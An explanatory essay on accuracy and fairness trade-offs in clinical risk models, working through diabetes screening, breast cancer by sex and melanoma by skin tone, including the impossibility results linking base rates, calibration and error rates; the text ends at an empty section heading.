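# Accuracy and fairness in clinical prediction when age, sex, race or skin tone predicts disease

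## Risk factors, shortcuts and the main fairness criteria

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's information to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop it. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to screen, whom to treat and whom to move up a waiting list. Some of the most informative inputs are sensitive attributes, such as age, sex, race or skin tone, which are suspect grounds for treating people differently. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women than in men. A model that had no information about sex, either directly or through other inputs, would assign the same risk to a man and a woman of the same age and family history, overestimating his risk and underestimating hers.

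Hardly anyone would remove sex from a breast cancer model, but race is much more controversial because in a medical formula it is usually a proxy, a variable that stands in for the causes it correlates with, such as ancestry, exposure or access to care. A 2025 review, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, describes medical organisations in the US and Europe reconsidering their use of race, with some removing it altogether. It also reports the concern that losing a strong predictor could make disparities worse.

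### How an estimate becomes a decision

Clinicians cannot measure a patient's risk of disease directly, as they can blood pressure. A modeller can only count how often the disease occurred among people who share chosen characteristics with the patient. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that choosing different characteristics gives the same patient a different risk, often a very different one. A model that leaves out sex therefore estimates a different risk for a woman, the risk among similar women and men combined, rather than giving a more neutral estimate of the same risk.

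A decision threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the doctor recommends a test or treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives this threshold from the burdens and benefits of the possible outcomes. In a simple case, a screening test imposes a burden C, counting money, time and worry, on everyone who takes it and brings a benefit B to those who have the disease. Testing a person with risk r then has an average net benefit of rB − C, which is positive when r exceeds C/B. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 1.5% for diabetes screening, which in this simple model means the benefit of detecting one case equals the burden of about 67 tests. If burdens and benefits are the same for everyone and the risk estimates are accurate, a single threshold gives each person the best available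 decision, regardless of group.

Accuracy includes both how well a model ranks patients and how well its predicted risks match observed rates. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Random scores give an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. Halving every prediction of a calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same, but makes every predicted risk too low. Assigning everyone the average risk gives perfect calibration but an AUC of 50%. A decision threshold is an absolute risk, so decisions depend on calibration near it. A change of inputs that barely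 affects the AUC can still move many patients across the threshold.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this in data on 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. They fitted a race-free model, which estimated diabetes risk from age and body mass index (BMI), and a race-aware model, which also used race and ethnicity. Among people with a race-free estimate of 1%, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people actually had diabetes. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 gets a race-free estimate of 1.15%, which is below the screening threshold, yet close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. A 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 gets an estimate of 1.9% and is recommended for screening, although the rate among such patients is 1.3%. Under the race-free model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would wrongly go unscreened and about 9% of White patients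 would be screened needlessly. These figures are calculated from a survey and an assumed threshold. They count screening decisions and don't measure how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped patients.

### Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups

Removing the attribute is one idea of fairness. The main alternatives look at a model's results instead of its inputs.

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group. For breast cancer, it would send as large a share of men as of women for mammography, leading to both unnecessary and missed tests. Equalized odds requires both sensitivity and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it flags. Equal opportunity requires only equal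 sensitivity. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, x percent of the people with a predicted risk of x percent have the outcome. Some authors, including Corbett-Davies and Goel, use a looser version that requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group, whatever that rate is.

The race-aware diabetes model is well calibrated in each group, but with a single threshold of 1.5% it fails the other two fairness criteria. It flags 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Among patients with diabetes, it misses 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would give both groups a miss rate of 0.7%. Those thresholds would lead to testing White patients with a 1% risk,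 for whom the test does more harm than good, and would exclude Asian patients with a 2% risk, for whom it is useful.

An accurate model can err more often in one group for a reason economists call infra-marginality. Whether groups are held to the same threshold shows in how the model treats people whose risk is just above or just below 1.5%. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is spread within the group. More White patients have risks close to or below 1.5%, so more of their few cases fall below it. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates reflect the shapes of these risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

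That conclusion depends on the risk estimates being accurate. If a model fits one group poorly, a gap in sensitivity may be the first sign. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept this for speech recognition, where nobody expects Black speakers to be inherently harder to transcribe, so a doubled error rate is good evidence of a fault. In medicine, comparing sensitivity between groups is useful to the extent that there is reason to expect the disease to be equally common and equally easy to detect in both.

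### Why unequal base rates set the criteria against each other

A little algebra shows that the conflict is no accident of the diabetes data. Take a group of N people with base rate p, the share who have the disease. The model correctly flags p × N × sensitivity of them. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive calls that are correct. Every correct call then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Dividing the false calls by the (1 − p) × N people without the disease gives the false positive rate:

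FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds of disease, p/(1 − p). For example, if a rare disease is a hundred times as common in women as in men, a test with equal PPV and sensitivity in both groups must have a false positive rate about a hundred times as high in women as in men.

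Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as White defendants who did not. The vendor replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, equal PPV makes unequal error rates unavoidable.

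Paulus and Kent work through a medical example with 100 people in each group and a disease that affects 20% of group A and 30% of group B. The last row shows what happens to group B if a positive or negative result has to mean roughly the same in both groups.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV | Disease among people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | about 6% |
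| Group B, same error rates as A | 30% | 80% | 20% | about 63% | about 10% |
| Group B, same meaning of a result as in A | 30% | 90% | about 39% | 50% | about 7% |

An equal PPV at one threshold is not quite the same thing as calibration. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still yield unequal PPVs, because the flagged members of one group may lie further above the line. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove the conflict for the scores themselves. They ask for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance, which carry equalized odds over from yes-or-no calls to scores: people without the disease should have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people with the disease the same average score, y. Calibration fixes a group's overall average score at its base rate, so

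(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that more women than men carry. Either the test's probabilities are skewed for one sex, or average scores differ between healthy women and healthy men, or they differ between female and male carriers.

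When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity conflicts with both calibration and equalized odds. A calibrated model's average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so the average scores also differ. Under equalized odds, sensitivity and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in every group, and the flagged share of a group is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. This share changes with p unless sensitivity equals the FPR, in which case a flag carries no information about the disease.

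The theorem doesn't determine which criterion to give up, but experiments give some idea of how enforcing each one affects performance. Corbett-Davies and Goel tried to equalise false positive rates between Black and White defendants by making the scores of Black defendants less precise. The rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 76% to 57%, barely better than chance. In medicine, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models with penalties for group differences in predictions, across 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and sensitive attribute. The penalties almost always worsened several measures of performance within the groups.

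Calibration within groups is easier to achieve, but it is a weaker guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people in poor neighbourhoods. Similarly, a model that gave every woman the average woman's risk of breast cancer would be calibrated by sex but could not distinguish higher-risk women from lower-risk ones. A model also needs to rank people well by risk within each group.

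### What removing an input can cost

Removing an input cannot improve the best achievable prediction for a fixed population, because one can always ignore an input. If we measure error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, removing an attribute increases the average error of the best prediction by exactly the average squared difference between the risk calculated with the attribute and the risk calculated without it. The increase is zero if the attribute doesn't change anyone's calculated risk.

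Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare the best single classifier that lacks the sensitive attribute with the best pair of classifiers, one for each group. They prove that with unlimited data the separate classifiers never do worse in either group. The advantage is largest when the groups have similar distributions of the other inputs but the same inputs imply different risks, as when a breast cancer model for men and women contains only age and family history. It shrinks when the same inputs imply similar risks in both groups, or when the groups' inputs hardly overlap, because the inputs then reveal the group anyway.

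This last condition is common in practice. A model may infer sex or age from hundreds of laboratory values or a whole X-ray image, in which case deleting the field that states either changes little. The proof also assumes unlimited data, but a hospital may have only a few hundred patients from a minority group. A separate model for that group may overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in those few records, and Wang and colleagues find that this can cancel the benefit. Paulus and Kent suggest less drastic remedies where there is enough data, such as adding group membership to a shared model as another input, with a few interactions. A change in predicted risk alters a decision only if it crosses the threshold, and in the diabetes survey most patients were well above the 1.5% threshold under either model.

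The remaining reason is that the guarantee holds only for the population that supplied the data. If the link between the attribute and the disease is different where doctors use the model, a model that includes the attribute may be less accurate than one that leaves it out.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities

A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted the label in the training data, though the link will not hold when the model is used. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, give chest tubes as an example. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube predicts that diagnosis very well in an archive of old X-rays, but it does not help diagnose a patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. Sensitive attributes can also be shortcuts, or they can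 be real risk factors, and it is difficult to know which.

In *No Fair Lunch* (2023 preprint, published in a journal in 2024), Jones, Castro and colleagues take a causal approach to the question. They divide the content of a medical image into features that indicate the disease and features that indicate the patient's group. In an unbiased dataset, the group features don't improve prediction of the label once the disease features are known. They describe three ways a dataset can violate this condition, and for each they give one example in which a model should use the group features and one in which it should not.

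A prevalence disparity is a difference between groups in how common a disease is. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that reads brain scans for it should take age into account. But consider a model that learns to predict biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions taken at dermatology clinics. If patients of one race have poorer access to those clinics, the frequency of cancer in the photographs reflects who was able to attend.

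In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different between groups. Breast tissue differs in density between women and men, so a tumour looks different in each, and a good model needs to allow for that. Jones and colleagues contrast this with two regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness. A model trained on data from both regions will associate the traces each region's scanners leave in the images with early or late disease, and will make errors once the referral rules change.

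Annotation disparities are differences between groups in how labels are assigned. Some are medically appropriate. Doctors consider age when they decide whether a scan shows osteoporosis or a similar condition, so two patients of different ages with the same scan may properly receive different diagnoses. Labeling errors can also create disparities. If a language model labeled chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and was less accurate in Spanish than in English, patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals would have more wrong labels, and an image model trained on those labels would learn to reproduce the mistakes.

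Jones and colleagues divide causal links into fair pathways, which a model should use, and unfair pathways, which it should not. Their rough test is whether the link would still exist if the model were used in an unbiased setting. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease there, but the effect of unequal access to dermatologists would disappear. The test replaces a dispute about fairness with the easier question of how the data will differ from the population in which doctors use the model.

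In each of the pairs above, analysing the records alone cannot show whether the fair or the unfair causal explanation is correct. If an archive shows more cancer in one group, the cause could be a biological difference or a difference in who reached the clinic. Distinguishing between them requires other evidence, such as known biology, a record of how the data were collected, or a second, better measurement. The diabetes survey includes such a measurement, because every participant had a blood test, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model only on doctors' diagnoses, it underestimated the true risk in all groups, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though race and ethnicity were among its inputs. Such a model can be perfectly calibrated to diagnoses, so the error is visible only when its predictions are compared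 with the blood tests.

The answer also depends on what one counts as unbiased. If a disease is more common in one racial group because of poverty and pollution, the cause is unjust, and the link would fade in a just society. But the link will still be present in the clinic next year, and a model that leaves it out will underestimate risk for the people who suffered the injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about courts, that a difference that grew out of past discrimination can still accurately describe present risk. Jones and colleagues call their own test simplistic and want a medical ethicist's judgement alongside it.

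The remedy depends on the cause of the disparity. Where the pathway is fair, Jones and colleagues recommend ordinary training for accuracy, with the attribute as an explicit input if necessary. Where a prevalence disparity is unfair, one can rebalance the data or try adversarial removal, which trains a model so that a second model cannot recover the sensitive attribute from its internal representation. Doing the same for age in an Alzheimer's model would discard a real risk factor. Unfair presentation disparities generally require better data, and unfair annotation disparities generally require consistent new labels.

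Their advice on metrics needs more caution. They favour demographic parity and related criteria when a pathway is unfair, and equal opportunity when it is fair. But the diabetes model violates equal opportunity even though its predicted risks are accurate and its threshold is the same for everyone. When a difference in prevalence is fair, we should expect equal sensitivity from a nearly perfect classifier, but most risk scores are far from perfect.

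### Polar and non-polar decisions

How much any of these criteria should count depends on what the prediction is for. Paulus and Kent call a decision polar when everyone being assessed wants the same result. Every patient on a transplant list wants to rank high enough for a donor organ, and an organ given to one patient is unavailable to another. People want a low score when an agency uses predictions to look for child abuse or to commit people to hospital against their will. A decision is non-polar when each patient wants an accurate prediction, whether it is high or low. Someone deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, gains nothing from an estimate of heart disease risk that is too high or too low.

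Paulus and Kent argue that non-polar decisions involve no competing claims that need to be settled fairly, so an unbiased model is enough. If race predicts the outcome over and above the other inputs, leaving it out makes decisions worse for all groups. Minority patients are likely to lose the most, since the pooled estimate mainly reflects the majority. Polar decisions are different because accuracy benefits the institution that does the rationing and may harm the person with the low score. Paulus and Kent compare them to lending, where they would rule out race as an input even if it substantially improved forecasts of default. They see two broad strategies for polar decisions, both contestable. One is to use only well-established causal variables as inputs, and the other is to adjust the results until they are more nearly equal across groups.

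Whether a prediction is polar can depend on how it is used and whether care is scarce. Diabetes screening is non-polar as long as every eligible adult can have the test. If a clinic has half as many appointments as candidates, it becomes polar, because a high score helps a candidate get an appointment. Paulus and Kent cite kidney function equations, which guide one patient's drug dose and another's place on a transplant list.

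They also concede that some objections to race in medical models have little to do with fairness in this sense. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who set out the case for the race-aware diabetes model, say the most important is that such a model may encourage the belief that racial groups differ by nature, and so deepen the distrust that many minority patients already feel towards medicine. They think this harm could conceivably outweigh the gain in accuracy. They can estimate a race-free model's screening errors from their survey data, but not the effect of a race-aware model on distrust.

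## Sex and breast cancer

About 13% of women in the United States develop breast cancer in their lifetime, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer* (2026). Men's lifetime risk is about 1 in 755, or 0.13%, according to the society's *Key Statistics for Breast Cancer in Men* (2025), so women's risk is roughly a hundred times men's. For 2026, the society expects 321,910 invasive cancers and 42,140 deaths among women. It expects 2,670 cancers and 530 deaths among men, as cited in Living Beyond Breast Cancer's *Men with breast cancer*. Lifetime risks in Germany are similar, at 12.4% for women and 0.1% for men, according to *Clinical, therapeutic and prognostic differences between male and female patients* (2025).

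Screening could explain some of the gap in cases. Health services invite women but not men for regular mammograms (breast X-rays), which find some tumours that would never have caused symptoms. Deaths depend much less on who has had a mammogram, and about 80 women still die of breast cancer for every man who does. That ratio would be higher if men survived the disease as often as women do. *Temporal Trends, Demographic Patterns, and Disparities in Male Breast Cancer Mortality* (2025) puts five-year survival at 84% for men and 91% for women.

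The biology is also fairly well understood. The breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen explains that high testosterone and low oestrogen stop breast development in boys at puberty. Men keep some undeveloped milk ducts and usually have no lobules, the glands that produce milk. Men with lower testosterone or higher oestrogen than usual have a higher risk. *Male Breast Cancer in a Bronx Urban Population* (2026) lists as risk factors Klinefelter syndrome, in which a man has an extra X chromosome and low testosterone, and liver disease, which can raise oestrogen. The link between sex and breast cancer would therefore remain if women and men had equal access to care, so it passes Jones and colleagues' rough test for a fair pathway.

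### The cost of flagging equal shares

Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men at the American lifetime risks, about 130 women and one man will develop breast cancer (the average for men is 1.3). A perfect predictor would flag those 131 people and nobody else. Demographic parity rules this out because it requires flagging as many men as women. The table shows the best possible results under that rule, given perfect knowledge of who will develop the disease.

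| Flagged in each group | Cancers missed | Healthy people flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 0 | 131 |
| 1 | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| 65 | 65 | 64 | 129 |
| 130 | 0 | 129 | 129 |
| 200 | 0 | 269 | 269 |

When women and men get the same number of flags, from one to 130 each, adding one flag to each group identifies one more woman with cancer but wrongly flags one more healthy man. The total number of errors therefore stays at 129.

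Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that no method can avoid this. Call the share of a group that a model classifies wrongly its error rate. If a model satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in women + error rate in men ≥ |base rate in women − base rate in men|.

In the example, the right side is 13.0% − 0.1% = 12.9%, or 129 errors in total among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, which matches the minimum in the table. If 13% of women will have cancer and the model flags a share f of all women, it must misclassify at least |f − 13%| of women, however well it chooses whom to flag. Likewise, it must misclassify at least |f − 0.1%| of men. Demographic parity makes f the same in both groups, so by the triangle inequality the two error rates add up to at least 12.9%. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that or more, about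 6.5%.

The bound counts all errors equally, however harmful they are. If a flag leads to a mammogram, 130 flags in each group is much the best of the options with 129 errors, because it finds every cancer and the errors are all unnecessary tests in men. If a flag leads to preventive surgery, those errors are far more harmful. The count does show that even perfect foresight helps little under demographic parity, since it makes only two fewer errors than flagging nobody. Zhao and Gordon also note that their bound weighs both groups equally, whatever their size. A model's overall error rate can be small even when a minority bears most of the errors.

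Real screening programmes don't have a perfect predictor and invite nearly everyone in a broad category, such as women between certain ages. At the lifetime risks above, applying demographic parity to such a programme would double the number of people tested and find at most one more cancer for every 130 it already finds. However, the American College of Radiology's *Male Breast Cancer Screening* criteria, published in November 2025, rate screening mammograms as usually appropriate for men at higher-than-average risk.

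### Equalized odds and calibration

A perfect predictor can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration within groups, but not demographic parity, so the difficulty with the first two begins only when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both sexes, and so satisfies equalized odds. It flags 104 of the 130 women with cancer and 87 of the 870 without it, so 54% of flagged women have the disease. It also flags about 100 healthy men and, probably, the one man with cancer, so about 1% of flagged men have the disease. A doctor who ordered a biopsy after every positive result would perform about two for each cancer found in women and about a hundred for each cancer found in men.

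A calibrated model with one threshold has the opposite problem, as in diabetes screening. If the threshold is a lifetime risk of 5%, the model will find most women's cancers but miss most men's, because an average man's risk is far below 5%. But a threshold low enough to equalise sensitivity would send very large numbers of men for tests that are more likely to harm than help them.

A calibrated model can still flag men at high risk. Men with a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene have a lifetime breast cancer risk of about 8%, according to the Bronx study. That is about sixty times the average man's risk.

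A model with no information about sex or anything correlated with it could do no better, on average, than give both groups the pooled risk of 6.6%, which is half the true risk for women and about 50 times the true risk for men. It would also rank people less accurately. In the example, sex alone gives an AUC of about 76%, because nearly everyone who develops the disease is a woman, while more than half of those who don't are men. *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence* tested BOADICEA, a leading risk model, on 217,885 women in UK Biobank, a large British health study. With family history, questionnaire answers and genetic data, it reached an AUC of 66%. BOADICEA's task was different, because it had to rank women against each other, which sex cannot do. But in a population of both men and women, sex is likely to contribute more than any other single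 input.

### Representations with no trace of sex

The early layers of an image model turn the picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layers compute a prediction from it. Researchers have found that these representations differ between demographic groups even when the model was trained only to detect disease. This has led to proposals to remove demographic information from the representations, for instance by adversarial training.

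Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* why making a model's representations invariant to sex would be a mistake for a disease like breast cancer. If the representations have the same distribution in women and men, then so do the predictions computed from them. The model must then flag equal shares of both sexes, which is demographic parity, so Zhao and Gordon's bound applies.

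Accurate predictions of breast cancer reveal sex, since 130 of the 131 people whom a perfect predictor flags are women. Predicting more diseases reveals more about a person's group. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups with randomly chosen rates for each disease and tried to guess a person's group from the diagnoses alone. Their guesses became more accurate as they added diseases. Some trace of sex should therefore be expected in a good model's representation, and it does not show that the model uses sex improperly.

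Removing the trace of sex from a network's representations can even cause the unequal treatment that people were worried about. If a disease looks different in women and men, the network can produce representations that match across the sexes only by encoding similar patients differently according to their sex. Petersen and colleagues think critics usually want something else, that a prediction should stay the same if the patient's sex were different and everything else were equal. This would allow predictions to correlate with sex through features that matter for the disease. But it is hard to apply to a mammogram, because sex shaped the breast in the image and nobody can say what "everything else" would include.

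A less demanding proposal is to remove traces of sex separately among people with cancer and among people without it. The model can then flag more women than men, and its predictions satisfy equalized odds. But Petersen and colleagues point out that its risk scores then run into the conflict with calibration within groups that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Bayes' rule shows how large the error would be:

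odds of cancer given a score = odds before the score × (frequency of the score in people with cancer / frequency in people without it).

The proposal makes the last factor the same for both sexes. But the odds before the score are 130 to 870 for women and 1 to 754 for men, about 113 times lower. A score that corresponds to a 50% risk (even odds) in women therefore corresponds to a 0.9% risk (odds of 1 to 113) in men. A modeller who only wants to equalise error rates in yes-or-no decisions can do so without matching the scores, for example by setting a different threshold for each sex.

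Matching representations within a diagnosis also ignores how advanced the disease is. *Temporal Trends* reports that nearly half of men's breast cancers have spread beyond the breast when doctors find them, compared with 31% of women's. To match the representations of men and women with cancer, a model would have to encode some advanced tumours in men the same way as earlier ones in women, and give both the same score.

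### A man with a breast lump

The figures so far describe the general population, but a man who has found a lump in his breast already has a symptom that most men never have. *Age and sex can predict cancer risk in people referred* (Gathani, Cutress and colleagues, 2023) covers everyone whom doctors in England referred urgently to a breast clinic in 2019–20. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 5.7% of the 411,836 women and 1.1% of the 21,473 men. Among people referred, women were therefore about five times as likely as men to be diagnosed with cancer, compared with about a hundred times in the general population.

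Most of the hundredfold difference therefore arises before patients reach the clinic. Doctors urgently referred about 1,750 of every 100,000 women and 95 of every 100,000 men, a ratio of 18. Multiplying that ratio by the fivefold difference among those referred gives almost exactly the ratio in the population. By Bayes' rule, with the clinic's base rates, evidence that gives a woman a 50% risk gives a man about 15%, if the evidence is equally informative in both sexes. A model that ignored sex would still overstate the man's risk, but by much less than in the general population.

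Age matters about as much as sex at this stage. Cancer rates rose from 0.3% among referred women under 30 to 30.9% among those 80 and over. Among referred men, they rose from 0.3% under 50 to 2.4% in their seventies. A referred man in his seventies was therefore more likely to have cancer than a referred woman in her thirties, whose risk was 1.5%. But at the same age, women's risk was at least six times men's, so age cannot replace sex as an input.

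Gathani and colleagues want doctors to use both age and sex when deciding how urgently to refer patients. They propose sending men of any age and women under 30 to routine appointments and all women over 70 to urgent ones, which would cut urgent referrals by about 50,000 a year. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises urgent referral when the risk of cancer exceeds 3%, and no age group of men reached that figure. Clinics are short of staff, and four in ten patients waited longer than the recommended 14 days in 2021–22. Paulus and Kent would call this a polar decision, because an earlier appointment for one person can mean a later one for another.

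*Male Breast Cancer* (2026), a review, reports that men already typically wait six to nine months after their first symptoms before seeing a doctor. The proposal would add little to this delay, since everyone would still get a diagnosis within 28 days, though Gathani and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a month's delay can worsen outcomes. A stronger objection is that an average risk for all men leaves out examination findings. In *A longitudinal observational study of male referrals and adherence to imaging guidelines* (2026), eight of 148 men at one clinic had cancer, and the clinical examination had already raised suspicion in seven of them. A risk estimate that combined sex, age and examination findings could keep such men on the urgent list. Gathani and colleagues are sceptical of sorting patients by symptoms alone, because low-risk symptoms such as pain often occur together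 with a lump.

### Different tissue and few male patients

Once a man has a mammogram, the presentation disparity that Jones and colleagues describe matters as well as the difference in prevalence. A breast lump in a man is usually gynaecomastia, a benign growth of breast tissue. *The Management of Male patients in the Symptomatic Breast Clinic* (Mcguckin, 2024) reviews 1,190 men referred to a unit in Northern Ireland over seven years. About two thirds of those who had imaging had gynaecomastia, and only 11 men had breast cancer.

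Gynaecomastia can also distract from a cancer. *Evaluating a novel patient pathway to manage symptomatic breast referrals* followed 1,639 referrals that ended without a cancer diagnosis. Only one of these patients was later found to have breast cancer, a man whose mammogram had shown only gynaecomastia. He returned a year later with a separate mass. One case cannot establish a rate, but it illustrates a judgement that a model could hardly learn from images of women.

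Such a model would be trained on very few men. In England, one year of urgent referrals included 23,514 cancers in women and 232 in men. A training set with the same proportions and 2,000 cancers would contain about 20 from men, and an archive of routine screening would contain almost none. The model might rank men badly, by mistaking gynaecomastia for a tumour or missing a tumour beside it. Or it might rank them well but overstate their risk, because it learned how often a suspicious shadow is cancer in women. Adding sex as an input could correct the overstated risk with fairly little data. Correcting the ranking requires many more images of men, and a separate model for men would face the overfitting problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

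Jones and colleagues warn that a disease with a presentation disparity may not be equally predictable in every group, so lower accuracy in men would not prove that the model is flawed. One could compare the model with radiologists on the same men's images. If the radiologists found tumours that the model missed, the images must have contained enough information to detect them.

Radiologists seem to read men's mammograms well, though the evidence is thin. Yiming Gao and colleagues at New York University reviewed 2,052 breast imaging examinations of 1,869 men. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, screening mammograms had a sensitivity of 100% and found 18 cancers per 1,000 examinations in high-risk men. But only 271 of the examinations were for screening (Physician's Weekly, 2019), so the 100% figure is based on about five cancers. Finding all five is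 statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 50%.

There is even less evidence on AI in men. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) cites a screening trial with about 89,000 women, in which the software achieved an AUC of 80% and the radiologists 74%. No comparable test in men appears to exist. *Male Breast Cancer* (2025), a different review from the one above, has a section on AI, but the accuracy figures it quotes are for software that reads biopsies, and it doesn't identify any male sample behind them. It is therefore unknown whether mammography software works in men, and good results in women are weak evidence that it does because male breast tissue is different.

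Researchers often leave men out when they build breast cancer risk models. *Development and validation of a clinical prediction rule* (2014) used 7,784 consultations at a Dublin breast clinic to predict which patients with symptoms had cancer. The study excluded all 217 men, so the rule gives doctors no tested estimate for a man with a lump. By contrast, *The BOADICEA model of genetic susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancers* (2008) extended BOADICEA to cover male breast cancer, although the UK Biobank test of the model included only women.

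The best evidence that a model developed for women can work in men comes from polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Prediction of Breast and Prostate Cancer Risks in Male BRCA1 and BRCA2* (2017) found that a breast cancer score had an AUC of 59% in men with harmful variants of those genes, only slightly better than chance. *Breast and Prostate Cancer Risks for Male BRCA1 and BRCA2 Pathogenic Variant* tested a newer score, developed for women, in 483 men with BRCA1 variants and 1,318 with BRCA2 variants. Among the BRCA2 carriers, the estimated risk of breast cancer by age 85 ranged from 7.7% for men at the 5th percentile of the score to 18.4% for men at the 95th, which is above the average woman's lifetime risk. All the men had European ancestry and a high-risk variant, so the study does not show how well the score would work in other men.

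## Skin tone and melanoma

Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the skin cells that make the pigment melanin. The National Cancer Institute expects 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026. Lifetime risk is about 3% for White people, 0.5% for Hispanic people and 0.1% for Black people, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*.

Biology explains much of this difference. Ultraviolet radiation contributes to most melanomas. Melanin protects the deeper layers of the skin from this radiation (Culp and Lunsford, 2019, *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans*), and dark skin produces more melanin. The link between skin tone and melanoma would remain if everyone had equal access to dermatologists, so it passes Jones and colleagues' rough test for a fair pathway. But a skin cancer dataset can mix this difference in risk with a difference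 in access, as in their example of photographs from dermatology clinics.

### What race and Fitzpatrick type measure

Race is only a rough proxy for how skin reacts to the sun. Culp and Lunsford note that skin tone varies widely within racial groups and cite a survey in which about 13% of Black Americans reported a sunburn in the past year.

The usual alternative is the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts people into six types, from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns, always tans darkly). For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, with similar numbers of each type. All 33 patients with types I to III were White. Of the ten with type IV, four were White, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two were of other races.

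Weir and colleagues also measured skin colour with a colorimeter, a device pressed against the skin. The Monk scale matched these measurements better than Fitzpatrick types did, but neither matched them closely. For the Monk scale, a rater compares the skin with a palette of ten shades, whereas Fitzpatrick type comes from a question about burning and tanning. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, add that a person's Fitzpatrick type stays the same when they tan, and that the original scale had no categories for darker skin.

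Fitzpatrick type is a sensible input for estimating someone's risk of melanoma because it measures sensitivity to sunlight, which is closer than skin colour to the cause of most melanomas. A colour scale is more useful for checking whether an image classifier works equally well on all patients, since the classifier has to distinguish a lesion from the skin around it, and that depends on colour.

Many image archives have no skin tone labels, so researchers estimate tone from the pixels. When Weir and colleagues did this for dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin taken under special light, their estimates correlated poorly with the colorimeter readings (0 to 0.19, depending on the lighting). *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) estimated from pixels that types V and VI make up 8% of a training archive of 17,728 images. Dark skin is probably scarce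 in that archive, but the exact share is doubtful.

### Melanoma on palms and soles

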